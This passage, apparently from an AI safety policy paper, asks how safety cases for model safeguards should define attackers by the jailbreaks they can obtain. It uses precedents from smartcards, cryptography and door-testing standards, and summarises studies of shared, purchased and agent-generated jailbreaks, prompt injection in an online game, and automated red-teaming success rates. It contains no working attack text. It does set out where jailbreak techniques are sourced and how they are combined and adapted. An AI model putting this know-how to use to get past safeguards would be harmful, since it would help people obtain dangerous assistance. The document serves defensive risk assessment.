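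An invented attack shows how much difference this makes. An expert spends ten weeks studying a payment card, using public documents, a few cards, an ordinary computer and a card reader. She finds a flaw in the card's software and writes a script that lets anyone with a computer and a card reader break another card in under an hour, with no expertise. A real evaluation of a card would use only the smartcard table, but the general table is included for comparison.

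| Factor | General table, before publication | General table, after publication | Smartcard table, finding | Smartcard table, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

In the general table, the attack's score falls from 16 points to zero when the expert publishes her script. An attack that scores 16 requires "Moderate" attack potential, so a product with this flaw could still be certified as resisting "Enhanced-Basic" attackers. Once the script is public, the product fails at every level.

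In the smartcard table, finding the attack scores 11 and repeating it scores 2. ENISA has evaluators add the two scores because the complete attack includes both steps. The total of 13 is below the smartcard scale's lowest grade, "Basic", which starts at 16. The general table rated the unpublished attack as "Moderate", but totals from the two tables are not comparable.

The smartcard total also stays at 13 when the script goes online, because the method already assumes that the first attacker shares everything. Adding the columns makes sense for someone deciding whether a card is worth attacking. It is less helpful for judging the risk once the attack is public, because the 11 points of work are already done and each new attacker faces only the remaining 2.

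ENISA lets some of the points for finding an attack expire. If someone invents a new type of attack that also works on other products, evaluators count the time and expertise spent developing it only until a date set by the certification body. After that, they treat the technique as something attackers already have. The same idea suits jailbreaks, though a new technique would probably spread on forums before the date a committee set.

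ENISA describes full sharing as a worst case. Criminals who attack cards for money may not want to help their rivals. People who sell jailbreaks might not want to either, but a hobbyist who posts one for fun has no such reason to keep it secret.

The smartcard method has other limits that matter for AI. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation to an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, complains that people apply the method where it was never meant to be used, because there are few accepted alternatives. The method concentrates on physical attacks and barely considers attacks with several parts. Owners of connected devices worry more about remote attacks than owners of smartcards do, and can often install updates. When each device has its own key, stealing one key breaks only one device, unless the thief also finds an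 easy way to get the others. O'Donoghue calls attacks that scale in this way catastrophic. An AI model behind a website is more like these devices than like a smartcard. Its developer can update it overnight, but until then one attack method may work for every user.

Keeping attack potential scores current is an old problem. At a 2009 conference, an evaluator complained that the real world was two steps ahead of the certification world. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued that the scores should match the attacks "in the street" and that evaluators had to keep up with public knowledge.

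### Whose effort the red team measures

The number of hours a red team needs to get past the safeguards is good evidence of how hard they are to break. A developer can use it to compare two versions of its classifiers, or to test whether a new identity check slows people down. It is also a fair estimate of the effort real attackers will need, as long as they work alone and don't share their methods.

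Once attackers share methods, most of them will probably never do the work that the red team timed. Few people would spend 20 weeks looking for a jailbreak they could download in a minute. Measuring effort in dollars has the same problem. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with their toolkit cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an attacker who gets a copy of the jailbreak doesn't have to pay to find it.

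Sharing also changes which tester matters. A developer should care about the whole range of testers' times if attackers work alone, since each attacker will take a different amount of time. If they share, the fastest finder determines when everyone gets the jailbreak. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes one person 20 weeks on average, with exponentially distributed times, and 100 people search independently. The first of them will succeed after an average of 20/100 weeks, or about a day and a half. This surely exaggerates the effect, because the hardest jailbreaks need a minimum amount of work that adding people can't reduce, but more searchers do shorten the time to the first success.

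A developer can make effort a more useful measure by recording it in two parts, as the smartcard evaluators do. The first part is the time it takes to find a method, and the second is the time it takes to use the method for all the requests, including time lost to bans. An attacker who copies a method that someone else found spends only the second.

In the invented example, evading the safeguards took 20 weeks. Two developers could get that same result but face different increases in risk if someone published the jailbreak. At the first developer, testers spent 18 weeks finding a jailbreak and 2 using it, so publication would cut the project to 32 weeks and raise the added risk about ninefold. At the second, testers spent 10 weeks finding a jailbreak and another 10 using it, because monitoring kept catching them and they had to keep replacing their accounts. Publication there would cut the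 project to 40 weeks and raise the added risk less than fourfold.

If a safety case reported only the 20 weeks, the two companies would look equally safe. They are equally safe, at least on these numbers, until someone publishes a jailbreak. After that, the first company has more than twice the added risk of the second, and neither can work out its own risk without knowing which methods attackers can already get.

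## Defining attackers by the best attack they can obtain

If a developer's risk depends on which methods attackers can already get, the developer can use those methods to define the attackers. Let A(*t*, *b*) be the set of attacks that a person can obtain on date *t* for at most *b* dollars. The adversary class is everyone who can get one of these attacks and follow it. The safety case then claims that none of the attacks takes the risk above the developer's threshold:

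R(*x*) ≤ *T* for every attack *x* in A(*t*, *b*)

R(*x*) is the expected harm the model would add in a year if everyone in the class used attack *x*, and *T* is the threshold. (*t* now stands for a calendar date, not the time an attacker spends.) The best obtainable attack is the one with the highest R(*x*). If the claim holds for that attack, it holds for all the others.

Obtaining an attack and being able to carry it out are separate conditions. A published paper may describe a powerful attack, but if the attack takes months of programming to carry out, most people who download the paper can't use it.

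The developer controls only one part of the inequality's left-hand term, R(*x*), which it can lower by improving its safeguards. It can't remove an attack from the set once people have copies, so the set mostly grows over time, although it may occasionally shrink when a seller closes down. The set also grows with the budget, since anyone with $5,000 can get every attack that someone with $1,000 can.

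Attackers may also combine attacks. Suppose one public jailbreak gets answers to 60% of the requests a project needs, and another gets answers to the remaining 40%. Neither is enough alone, so a developer that tested them separately might conclude that both were tolerable. The set therefore has to include every combination whose total price is within the budget.

### Public, purchasable and private attacks

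The budget sorts attacks into three tiers:

- **Free and public.** Anyone can copy the attack, as the crossword solver did from a forum. These attacks make up A(*t*, 0).
- **Purchasable.** Someone sells the attack for *b* dollars or less.
- **Privately held.** The finder keeps the attack, shares it only with friends, or charges more than *b*.

The claim covers the public and purchasable tiers and leaves out the private one. Parts of this division already exist in published work. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard that requires a model to withstand "readily accessible" attacks, which is close to the public tier. Clymer and colleagues propose buying jailbreaks on the black market, which addresses the purchasable tier. However, the seller can keep a copy of a jailbreak and sell it again, so buying one reduces risk only if the developer uses it to fix the safeguards.

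A private attack can quickly become public through a single post, and it will rarely become private again. A developer might therefore make a separate claim for each tier, with more confidence about public attacks, which it can look for directly, than about attacks for sale.

### The cheaper of two routes

An attacker can find a method alone or get one from someone else. A sensible attacker takes the cheaper route, so the evasion cost is

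*E* = min(*F*, *C*)

where *F* is the time needed to find and use an attack of one's own, and *C* is the time needed to obtain and apply a shared one. In an invented example, finding an attack takes an expert 20 hours and a novice 200, and a copied attack takes either of them 2 hours.

| Attacker | Finding an attack | Copying an attack | Evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
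| Novice | 200 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |

Before anyone shares the attack, the novice needs ten times as long as the expert. Afterwards they need the same time, which is a tenth of what the expert needed before and a hundredth of what the novice needed. An estimate of 200 hours from a safety case that covered only novices would now be 100 times too high.

The gap between the novice and the expert closes completely only when copying an attack takes less time than the expert's own search. Suppose the attack costs $1,000 and both people would need 40 hours to earn that. Buying and using it then takes 42 hours, so the novice will buy it, but the expert will still spend 20 hours finding one. The novice now needs about twice as long as the expert, down from ten times as long.

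The rule also assumes that attackers know the shared attack exists. If only one novice in ten hears of a free attack, most of the risk comes from that tenth, who need only two hours to evade the safeguards. The average evasion time for all novices is still about 180 hours, which makes the risk look lower than it is.

The developer needs both *F* and *C*, because a red team that starts from nothing measures only *F* and the claim about A(*t*, *b*) concerns only *C*. Suppose the developer's own testers find a universal jailbreak in 20 hours and tell nobody else. The jailbreak isn't in A(*t*, *b*), so the developer could leave it unfixed and still make a true claim about obtainable attacks, even though an outside expert might find it within a week. Assessing obtainable attacks therefore adds to ordinary red-teaming but can't replace it.

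### How much adaptation to allow

The set of attacks an attacker can obtain should include modified versions of published jailbreaks as well as exact copies. Timm and colleagues expect published jailbreaks to work less well when copied word for word, because developers block the ones that circulate widely. They therefore take mechanisms from public sources and build their own versions. If only exact copies counted, a developer could pass by blocking every published text, even though anyone who changed a few sentences might still get through.

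If unlimited adaptation were allowed, the set of obtainable attacks would include whatever the best expert could build from public ideas, because nearly every new jailbreak borrows something from an old one. The attacker class would then no longer describe ordinary people with copied tools.

A safety case needs to state a limit between these extremes, such as any change that someone with no experience of jailbreaking could make in an hour by following public instructions. The developer can check this limit by giving published attacks to untrained people and seeing what changes they can make. The limit brings skill back into the definition, but only the small amount needed to use a tool.

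AI agents let an attacker achieve much more in an hour of adapting an attack, since a novice can ask an agent to do what once took an expert. Timm and colleagues allow an AI model to rewrite an attack once, provided it never sees the target's reply. They left out searches against the live model partly because running one for every jailbreak and every request would have been too expensive. An attacker has less reason to be deterred by the price, because one successful search may be enough.

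It seems right to count an agent's attacks as obtainable whenever people can get the agent and a run costs less than *b*, because the person using it does no more than a buyer would. But if agents become good enough at finding attacks, the budget will pay for discovering attacks as well as copying them, and *F* and *C* will be hard to tell apart. A developer would then have to run the same agents against its own model to learn which attacks are in the set.

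### What counts as a sale

An advertisement doesn't prove that an attack is for sale, because the seller may be lying or may deal only with people they know. A reasonable test is whether a stranger with the attacker class's budget and no special contacts could obtain a working attack.

Fraud raises the average price of getting a working attack. If each offer costs $1,000 and one in four is genuine, a buyer will spend $4,000 on average to get one that works. But about 58% of buyers with $3,000 would get a working copy within three purchases, since 1 − 0.75³ is roughly 0.58. A developer who sets *b* at $3,000 should therefore use the share of the class that would succeed, rather than rule out the attack because its average price exceeds *b*.

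Some sellers may keep a jailbreak secret, put the buyer's questions to the model themselves and sell the answers. The buyer gets the same help, so a definition that covered only buyers who obtain the jailbreak itself would miss this route to harm.

### Attackers who switch to an open-weight model

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case among the models an attacker might switch to, because users can remove their safeguards. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says that this is relatively straightforward for current models, with little loss of ability, and that uncensored versions are already widely available. Attackers who use these models must supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results than the leading models produce. Nobody can recall a released model, so better methods of removing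 safeguards developed later will also work on models that once seemed safe.

Switching to another model belongs in the baseline, which is the risk that would exist without the developer's model. Clymer and colleagues define their baseline as the existing risk if the developer doesn't release its assistant, which can include risk from other models. Switching doesn't belong in A(*t*, *b*) because it isn't an attack on the developer's own model, although an open-weight model that helps people write jailbreaks does belong there as a tool.

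The effect can be large. In the earlier invented example, 100 people a year attempted a project that took 60 weeks without AI, 50 with a safeguarded model and 30 with an unguarded one. If an open-weight model cut the project to 40 weeks, about 1.8 attempts a year would succeed without the developer's model. The developer's model would add no successes while its safeguards worked, because attackers would do better with the open-weight one. If someone published a universal jailbreak, the developer's model would add about 3.1 successes a year, compared with 4.7 when the baseline included no AI.

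If the open-weight model improved until the project took 30 weeks, the developer's model would add no risk even without safeguards. The safety case would then succeed even though about five attempts a year would still succeed. Each developer could also excuse weak safeguards by pointing to somebody else's model. A developer should therefore report the added risk against two baselines, one with the other available models and one without AI.

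### Strength as the cost of the best known attack

Cryptographers have long rated algorithms by the best attack available against them. *Recommendation for Key Management* (fifth revision, 2020), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an algorithm's security strength as a number associated with the work needed to break it. If the fastest attack is to try every key, an algorithm with a 128-bit key has 128 bits of strength, and an attacker needs 2¹²⁷ trials on average.

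Many algorithms have faster attacks, so their ratings are lower than their key lengths. RSA, a method for encryption and digital signatures, needs a 3,072-bit key for the same 128-bit rating, while methods based on elliptic curves need about 256 bits. None of these figures depends on the attacker's education or employer. NIST bases them on "currently known methods" and warns that new attacks may leave some algorithms completely insecure.

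A system is also only as strong as its weakest protection. The draft sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) gives the example of a 256-bit key encrypted with a 128-bit key. The longer key provides only 128 bits of security, because an attacker can attack the 128-bit key instead.

For algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* replaced exact numbers of bits of security with five broad categories, because nobody could predict future quantum computers or algorithms well. An algorithm qualifies for the lowest category only if every attack that breaks it takes at least roughly as much computation as searching for the key of a 128-bit cipher. The document also advises designers to rate their algorithms especially cautiously if the computation needed for the best known attack has recently dropped a lot. The same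 advice would suit an AI developer whose safeguards are repeatedly broken by new jailbreaks.

Barker and Barker describe the lowest category as secure against an attacker "presumed to lack the resources needed for a key search". This is very close to the proposal for AI, since it identifies attackers entirely by an attack beyond their resources.

The comparison with cryptography fails when an attack becomes public. Everyone knows how to try all the keys of a 128-bit cipher, but each attacker still has to do the work. A machine that made a billion billion trials a second would take about five trillion years on average to find the key. But a published jailbreak saves the next person nearly all the work. AI developers also have no equivalent to choosing a longer key, which lets cryptographers add an enormous safety margin.

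An assessment based on the best known attack is also only as good as the list of known attacks. Bernstein (2015), a cryptographer, complained that NIST still rated a 128-bit cipher and 256-bit elliptic curves as equally strong, ten years after he had disputed the comparison. The relevant attacks had already been public for years when he first objected. An AI developer can also overlook a public attack, especially one that appears only in a forum post.

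### Doors, tools and minutes

Physical security offers a precedent that is closer in some ways, because it limits what the attacker carries. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020) is a British standard for testing doors, windows, fences and other barriers against forced entry. In a rating such as C5, the letter (A to H) gives the set of tools and how many attackers there are, and the number (1 to 20) gives the minutes the product held out.

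Set A allows one person up to 2.5 kg of tools that are easy to conceal, such as pliers and a short lever. Set C allows 10 kg and adds an axe, a crowbar and a more powerful drill. Set H allows two people 25 kg each, including cutting torches and heavy saws. The testers use the methods they expect to work fastest with the permitted tools, and they may experiment beforehand. The product fails if they make a hole big enough for a person, which they check by passing a block of standard size through it.

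Like the claim about A(*t*, *b*), this claim concerns the best attack possible with a given collection of tools. BRE Global associates the sets with types of intruder, from opportunists to professionals, but products are rated against the tools.

LPS 1175 ratings used to follow a single scale that paired better tools with longer times. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* explains that a buyer who wanted five minutes of resistance had to specify a product that withstood tool set C, even if attackers were unlikely to bring those tools. Since 2019, buyers have been able to choose the tools and the time separately. An AI developer could similarly report how many hours its safeguards hold against public attacks, and how many against attacks costing up to $5,000.

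BRE Global also changes the sets as burglars' tools improve. The 2019 edition replaced a hand drill in set B with a small electric one, swapped mains-powered tools in the higher sets for portable ones, and added the second attacker to the top three. These revisions serve the same purpose as the date *t*. But according to City Security Magazine's *An effective response to risk diversity*, manufacturers didn't have to retest approved products as long as the paperwork stated which edition applied. An old rating can therefore stay in use after burglars' tools have improved. That may be acceptable for a garden gate, but a safety case for an AI model could be badly out of date within weeks.

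Resisting a break-in for several minutes is useful when someone is coming to help. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* describe the purpose of higher ratings as delaying intruders until security staff arrive. Delay helps an AI developer in the same way only if the developer notices the attempt and responds, for instance by banning the account. An unnoticed attacker can keep trying for months, and the only protection is that they may give up.

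Burglars' tools also differ from jailbreaks. Each burglar needs a saw and must cut through each door separately, making noise every time, whereas a universal jailbreak can be copied freely and works on the same model for everyone at once. BRE Global forbids its testers to alter their tools beyond normal maintenance, but people who use jailbreaks can change the wording whenever they like.

The standard forbids manufacturers from marking the rating on the side of the product that an intruder would see, and this small rule does carry over well to AI. A developer that lists the attacks it has tested, and how well each one worked, has a similar reason to show the full list to a regulator but not to the public.

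### A class with no fixed members

Critics can fairly object that nobody can say who is in the class, because its membership changes whenever someone publishes a jailbreak. This makes safety cases from different years harder to compare than under RAND's fixed descriptions of attackers.

The members change, but the rule for membership stays fixed, so a regulator can hold *b* at $5,000 and compare what that money bought in two years. The date in the claim also shows when the evidence was true, which makes it easier than with RAND's separate scores to see whether a developer has stopped updating it.

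The drawback is that the claim can become false before anyone at the company knows. A(*t*, *b*) contains all the attacks that exist, but a developer can test only those it has found, so every claim about the set depends on how well the developer searched.

Excluding private attacks is a more serious weakness. The people who hold them may be unusually capable, and one of them may be planning the harm the safety case addresses. The universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a model can resist the attacks in common use and still be vulnerable to some attacker.

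A developer can estimate the risk from private attacks separately. Red-team hours help because they indicate how many people could find an attack alone. The sudden break that Clymer and colleagues simulate also covers a private attack that becomes public, but the simulation gives much less reassurance about an undetected attacker who never shares the method. No definition of the attacker class can solve that problem, and defining the attackers as novices would leave out most of the people who hold private attacks.

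### Obtainable attacks for the safeguards, resources for the rest

A list of obtainable attacks doesn't show who wants to cause harm or whether they could act on the model's answers. A million people might copy a jailbreak to see whether it works, without any of them having a laboratory. A developer that treated them all as would-be weapon makers would greatly overstate the risk.

The best reply is to use the definition only for the step it describes, which is getting past the safeguards. As above, the risk from one attempt is *e* × *h*, where *e* is the chance of getting enough help past the safeguards and *h* is the chance of then causing harm. A hybrid definition sets *e* by the best attack the attacker can obtain and *h* by the attacker's knowledge, money and time. Intent affects *n*, the number of attempts in a year. The expected number of successes the model adds per year is the sum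 of *n* × *e* × *h* over all groups of attackers, if *h* counts only the increase over what each group could do without the model.

Suppose 100 novices and 5 trained biologists attempt the same project each year, and someone publishes a jailbreak that gives 90% of them the help they need. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Attempts a year (*n*) | Added chance of harm with full help (*h*) | *e* before | *e* after | Added successes before | Added successes after |
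|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 90% | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Biologists | 5 | 10% | 5% | 90% | 0.025 | 0.45 |

The total rises from 0.026 to 0.54 successes a year, about twentyfold. The biologists account for more than four-fifths of the increase, though there are only five of them. They already had the knowledge to use the answers, and the safeguards were their main obstacle. A safety case limited to novices would have missed most of this risk, and so would one based on the assumption that scientists were already as dangerous as they could be.

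The hybrid claim might read: "On 1 December 2026, no attack costing $5,000 or less raises expected harm above the threshold, given attackers with a science degree, $30,000 in total and a year to work." Attackers pay for the attack out of the $30,000, so a more expensive attack should come with a slightly lower *h*.

Clymer and colleagues are close to this position, since they require testers to have at least the novice's resources. A developer could turn their argument into the hybrid by also requiring testers to have every attack the novice could copy or buy.

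The two steps are easier to separate in biology than in cybersecurity. Someone could share a package that gets past a model's safeguards and also directs the model through a cyberattack, which would raise both *e* and *h* for anyone who downloaded it. The developer would then have to estimate *h* from what the package can do and give much less weight to the user's training. The hybrid also assigns the same *e* to everyone who has the attack, which is accurate only if novices can use a copied attack about as well as experts.

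## How far shared tools remove the skill gap

A novice can nearly always use a finished, working jailbreak about as well as an expert can, because the user only has to paste it in and add a question. This is less clear when the jailbreak has stopped working or when people have shared only a general method, because someone then has to adapt or build an attack, which may take skill.

One way to measure this is to calculate how much of the gap between novices and experts a tool closes:

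g = (w − u) / (s − u)

Here *u* is the novice's unaided success rate, *w* is the novice's rate with the tool, and *s* is the expert's rate. If a novice succeeds 5% of the time alone and 65% with the tool, and an expert succeeds 80% of the time, the tool closes 60 of the 75 percentage points between them, or 80% of the gap. Researchers have measured parts of this fraction, but usually with professionals or AI models instead of novices.

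### What an expert adds

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues built jailbreaks in two ways from the same stock of 67 techniques, most of them public. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. The table shows how many were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random combinations | Expert's combinations | Expert's rate divided by random rate |
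|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | none |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a person drawing combinations at random would try about 56 on average before finding a universal one, compared with about two for a person drawing from the expert's list. The real gap between experts and beginners is probably wider, because even the random combinations relied on professionals' work. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching, but its cost figures are for an attacker who also has FAR.AI's toolkit for combining them.

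Yet most of what the expert knew could be written down as a list. The expert reused a few techniques that work and left out those that add nothing or make an attack worse. The expert's jailbreaks also tended to succeed most where the random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of a weak model with a domain, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. Anyone who obtained the 500 combinations could pick one at random and have a 77% chance of getting a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so the shared list would close the whole skill gap for that person.

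For a safety case, the copied list is what should count, since a single leak would be enough to spread it. But it can go out of date. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, although the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Someone who had copied the list to get help with biology would have needed an expert again after the update.

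The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weak evidence about skill, because nobody can score below zero. Somebody has found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so breaking it may take a skill that the comparison didn't test. The comparison also used only one red-teamer, and another might have done much better or worse.

### Copies that still work and copies that don't

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of May 2026 gives the clearest case of a copied attack that still worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every harmful request that the testers asked directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded on 100% of requests without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. The testers also developed two attacks of their own, which took about 45 and 150 minutes but succeeded no more often,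 at 99.6% each.

Exact copies may usually do worse than that, as Timm and colleagues expect, because developers patch them. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 fits this expectation. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested the new model with attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition, and none worked. The attacks were prompt injections, instructions planted in material such as a web page to make an AI agent disobey its user, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 heavily against them. The result may not carry over to jailbreaks that seek dangerous information.

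Old attacks succeeded every time on one new model and never on another. How much a copied attack reduces the skill an attacker needs seems to depend largely on whether the developer has patched the model against it. The developer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro can still add protections to its own hosted service, but it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

Even good patching may leave a lot of risk. In the earlier invented example of novices and biologists, a published jailbreak gave 90% of attackers the help they needed. Suppose the developer patches that jailbreak and only a third of those people adapt it. The share who get help falls to 30%, and the model adds about 0.18 successes a year. That is a third of the 0.54 without the patch, but about seven times the 0.026 before anyone published the jailbreak.

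### Who copies attacks

An attack that anyone could copy does little harm if few people copy it. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied copying in Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account. Players tried to trick each other's models into granting access, and could read the full text of every attack on their own account.

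The game recorded 563,349 attacks between June 2023 and February 2024. When an attack broke a player's defence, that player used the same text against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating at the same time but had never reached the player. Players rarely reused attacks that had narrowly failed, even when the model's reply looked like a success.

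In 23.2% of the successful attacks that got a model to grant access directly, the attacker had received the text from someone else before first using it. The true share of borrowed attacks is probably higher, since a received text would have counted as new if the attacker changed a few words.

Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying, and newcomers did much less. If people who misuse AI models behave the same way, a shared jailbreak will mainly help those who are already trying and may not draw in many new people. In the notation used earlier, *e* would rise while *n*, the number of attempts, stayed about the same. But the game is a loose guide, because attacking was allowed and earned players money, and the models are several years old. The game also showed each attack to its victim, whereas a would-be weapon maker has to look for an attack.

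Players also patched their defences after break-ins. Of those who returned within a week, 78% changed their defence, and similar attacks then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against them, relative to other players. A copied attack therefore became much less useful against the people who had learned from it, though it could still work on everyone else. A company that hosts its own model has an advantage because one patch protects the model for all its users.

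### Sharing a method

People also share general methods, which describe how to go about an attack but leave the wording and the decisions to the user. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how much the user's ability matters with such methods. They had AI models play both attacker and target, because models' abilities are much easier to compare than people's.

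The researchers used 22 models as attackers, after removing their refusal training so that they would cooperate. They paired these attackers with 29 target models, making more than 600 pairs. Every attacker used the same four published methods, which imitate how human red-teamers persuade a model to comply. Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

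More able models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their exam scores. Success against a given target depended on the difference between the two models' scores. It declined gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, and fell sharply once the target scored higher.

Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a formula. They first convert each score to a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out the values near 0% and 100%. The capability gap *δ* is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the typical relationship across targets is

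logit(success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

The table works out some examples from this formula.

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Gap *δ* | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 40% | 80% | −1.79 | 2% |

All the attackers had the same four methods, yet the formula predicts success rates from 2% to 31% against the same target. Sharing a method that leaves the user to improvise does not make its users equally successful. A developer listing obtainable attacks should treat a published method differently from a finished jailbreak, because the method's success rate depends on who or what carries it out.

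Panfilov and colleagues also use the formula to forecast how human red-teamers will do against future models. Assuming a human expert would score 89.8% on the exam, they predict that the expert would succeed on about 31% of requests against a model with the same score, and on about 11% against one that scored 95%. If this is right, people's own skill at persuading models to comply will gradually stop mattering, as experts begin to fail almost as often as novices.

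There are good reasons to doubt this forecast. An exam score is an indirect measure of jailbreaking ability. These automated attackers also did not reuse tricks that had worked on earlier requests, as people can. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them. The targets included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the leading models. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that a model trained specifically to attack might be much better at it than its exam score suggests.

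### Agents that do the adapting

When an AI agent adapts the attack, the agent's ability matters more than the user's. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest their deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked whether a non-expert could use the many jailbreaks already known. Such a person has to choose a jailbreak that suits the target model and word the request well. Software can do both, and the best version succeeded on an average of 97% of requests across 15 open-weight models. The figure would probably be lower for the leading hosted models, because their developers usually add filters.

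In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) went further and left the whole conversation to an AI model. They gave four ordinary reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) a set of instructions, then had each one try to jailbreak nine target models. They conclude that this makes jailbreaking cheap and "accessible to non-experts".

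The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a fully harmful answer. The 2025 preprint of the study shows large differences between models. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got such an answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B managed only 12.86%, largely because it tended to reveal its tactics or lose track of whether it was the attacker or the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two out of 70. A novice with a good agent and a weak target would have needed hardly any skill, but none of the four agents would have been much use against Claude 4 Sonnet.

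All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved since. Wallace and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with human red-teamers at writing prompt injections against an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks on the target, and clearly better when it could. GPT-Red, an agent that OpenAI trained for this work, succeeded in far more scenarios than either. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

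It is quite uncertain whether the same holds for misuse jailbreaks. If it does, a novice with a general-purpose agent could adapt attacks about as well as a professional. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 for its own research, whereas the model might refuse to help a member of the public with an attack. Novices would more likely turn to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which may be less capable.

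Specialised agents could also create a new gap between attackers. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the corresponding stage of training its recent GPT-5 models, which is far beyond any novice's budget. In ten tests that involved stealing data, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier ones, but stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to make progress. Having the best agent may come to matter the way having the best human expert did, at least against well-defended models.

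People who could never afford an agent can still copy its finished attacks, but those attacks may not work against every model. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks against one model, and many of them failed when Wallace and colleagues tried them on eight others. The best-defended models also mostly resisted the agent itself. GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had switched off the additional protections that surround the model in its products.

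The earlier proposal to count any attack an affordable agent can find as obtainable is well supported for weakly defended models. For the best-defended models, it is more cautious than the evidence requires, because nobody has shown that a beginner using a cheap agent can reliably break them.

### What a copied jailbreak leaves out

A copied jailbreak doesn't give its user a laboratory or practical skill. It can also make the model's answers worse, because the model has to work through a convoluted prompt as well as the question, but this effect is much smaller in strong models than in weaker ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the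 most time to think. DeepSeek-V4-Pro likewise kept nearly all its ability in FAR.AI's test. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses in a safety case, which seems right, although jailbreaks did more damage on questions that took several steps of reasoning. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, the average loss was 40%, so a novice who wants the model to do the work, and not just answer questions, may still get noticeably less from a jailbroken model.

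## Finding out which attacks can be copied or bought

Other people's attacks help a novice only if the novice can obtain them, so a developer has to find out which attacks are available. It can keep an inventory of obtainable attacks, which is a dated list of every attack its searchers find that a member of the adversary class could copy for free or buy within the budget. The strongest attacks on the list are the developer's best estimate of the public attack frontier on that date, and a reviewer can check them by repeating the search.

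### Where to look

Timm and colleagues explain unusually clearly where they got their techniques. They took them from published papers, public code repositories, and the social media, forums and chat servers where people share and improve jailbreaks, then added a few of their own. They don't name black markets as a source. Of their 67 techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages.

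They describe the public material as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". Their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so nobody could list every attack that a person might assemble from public parts, but an inventory of the parts themselves is manageable.

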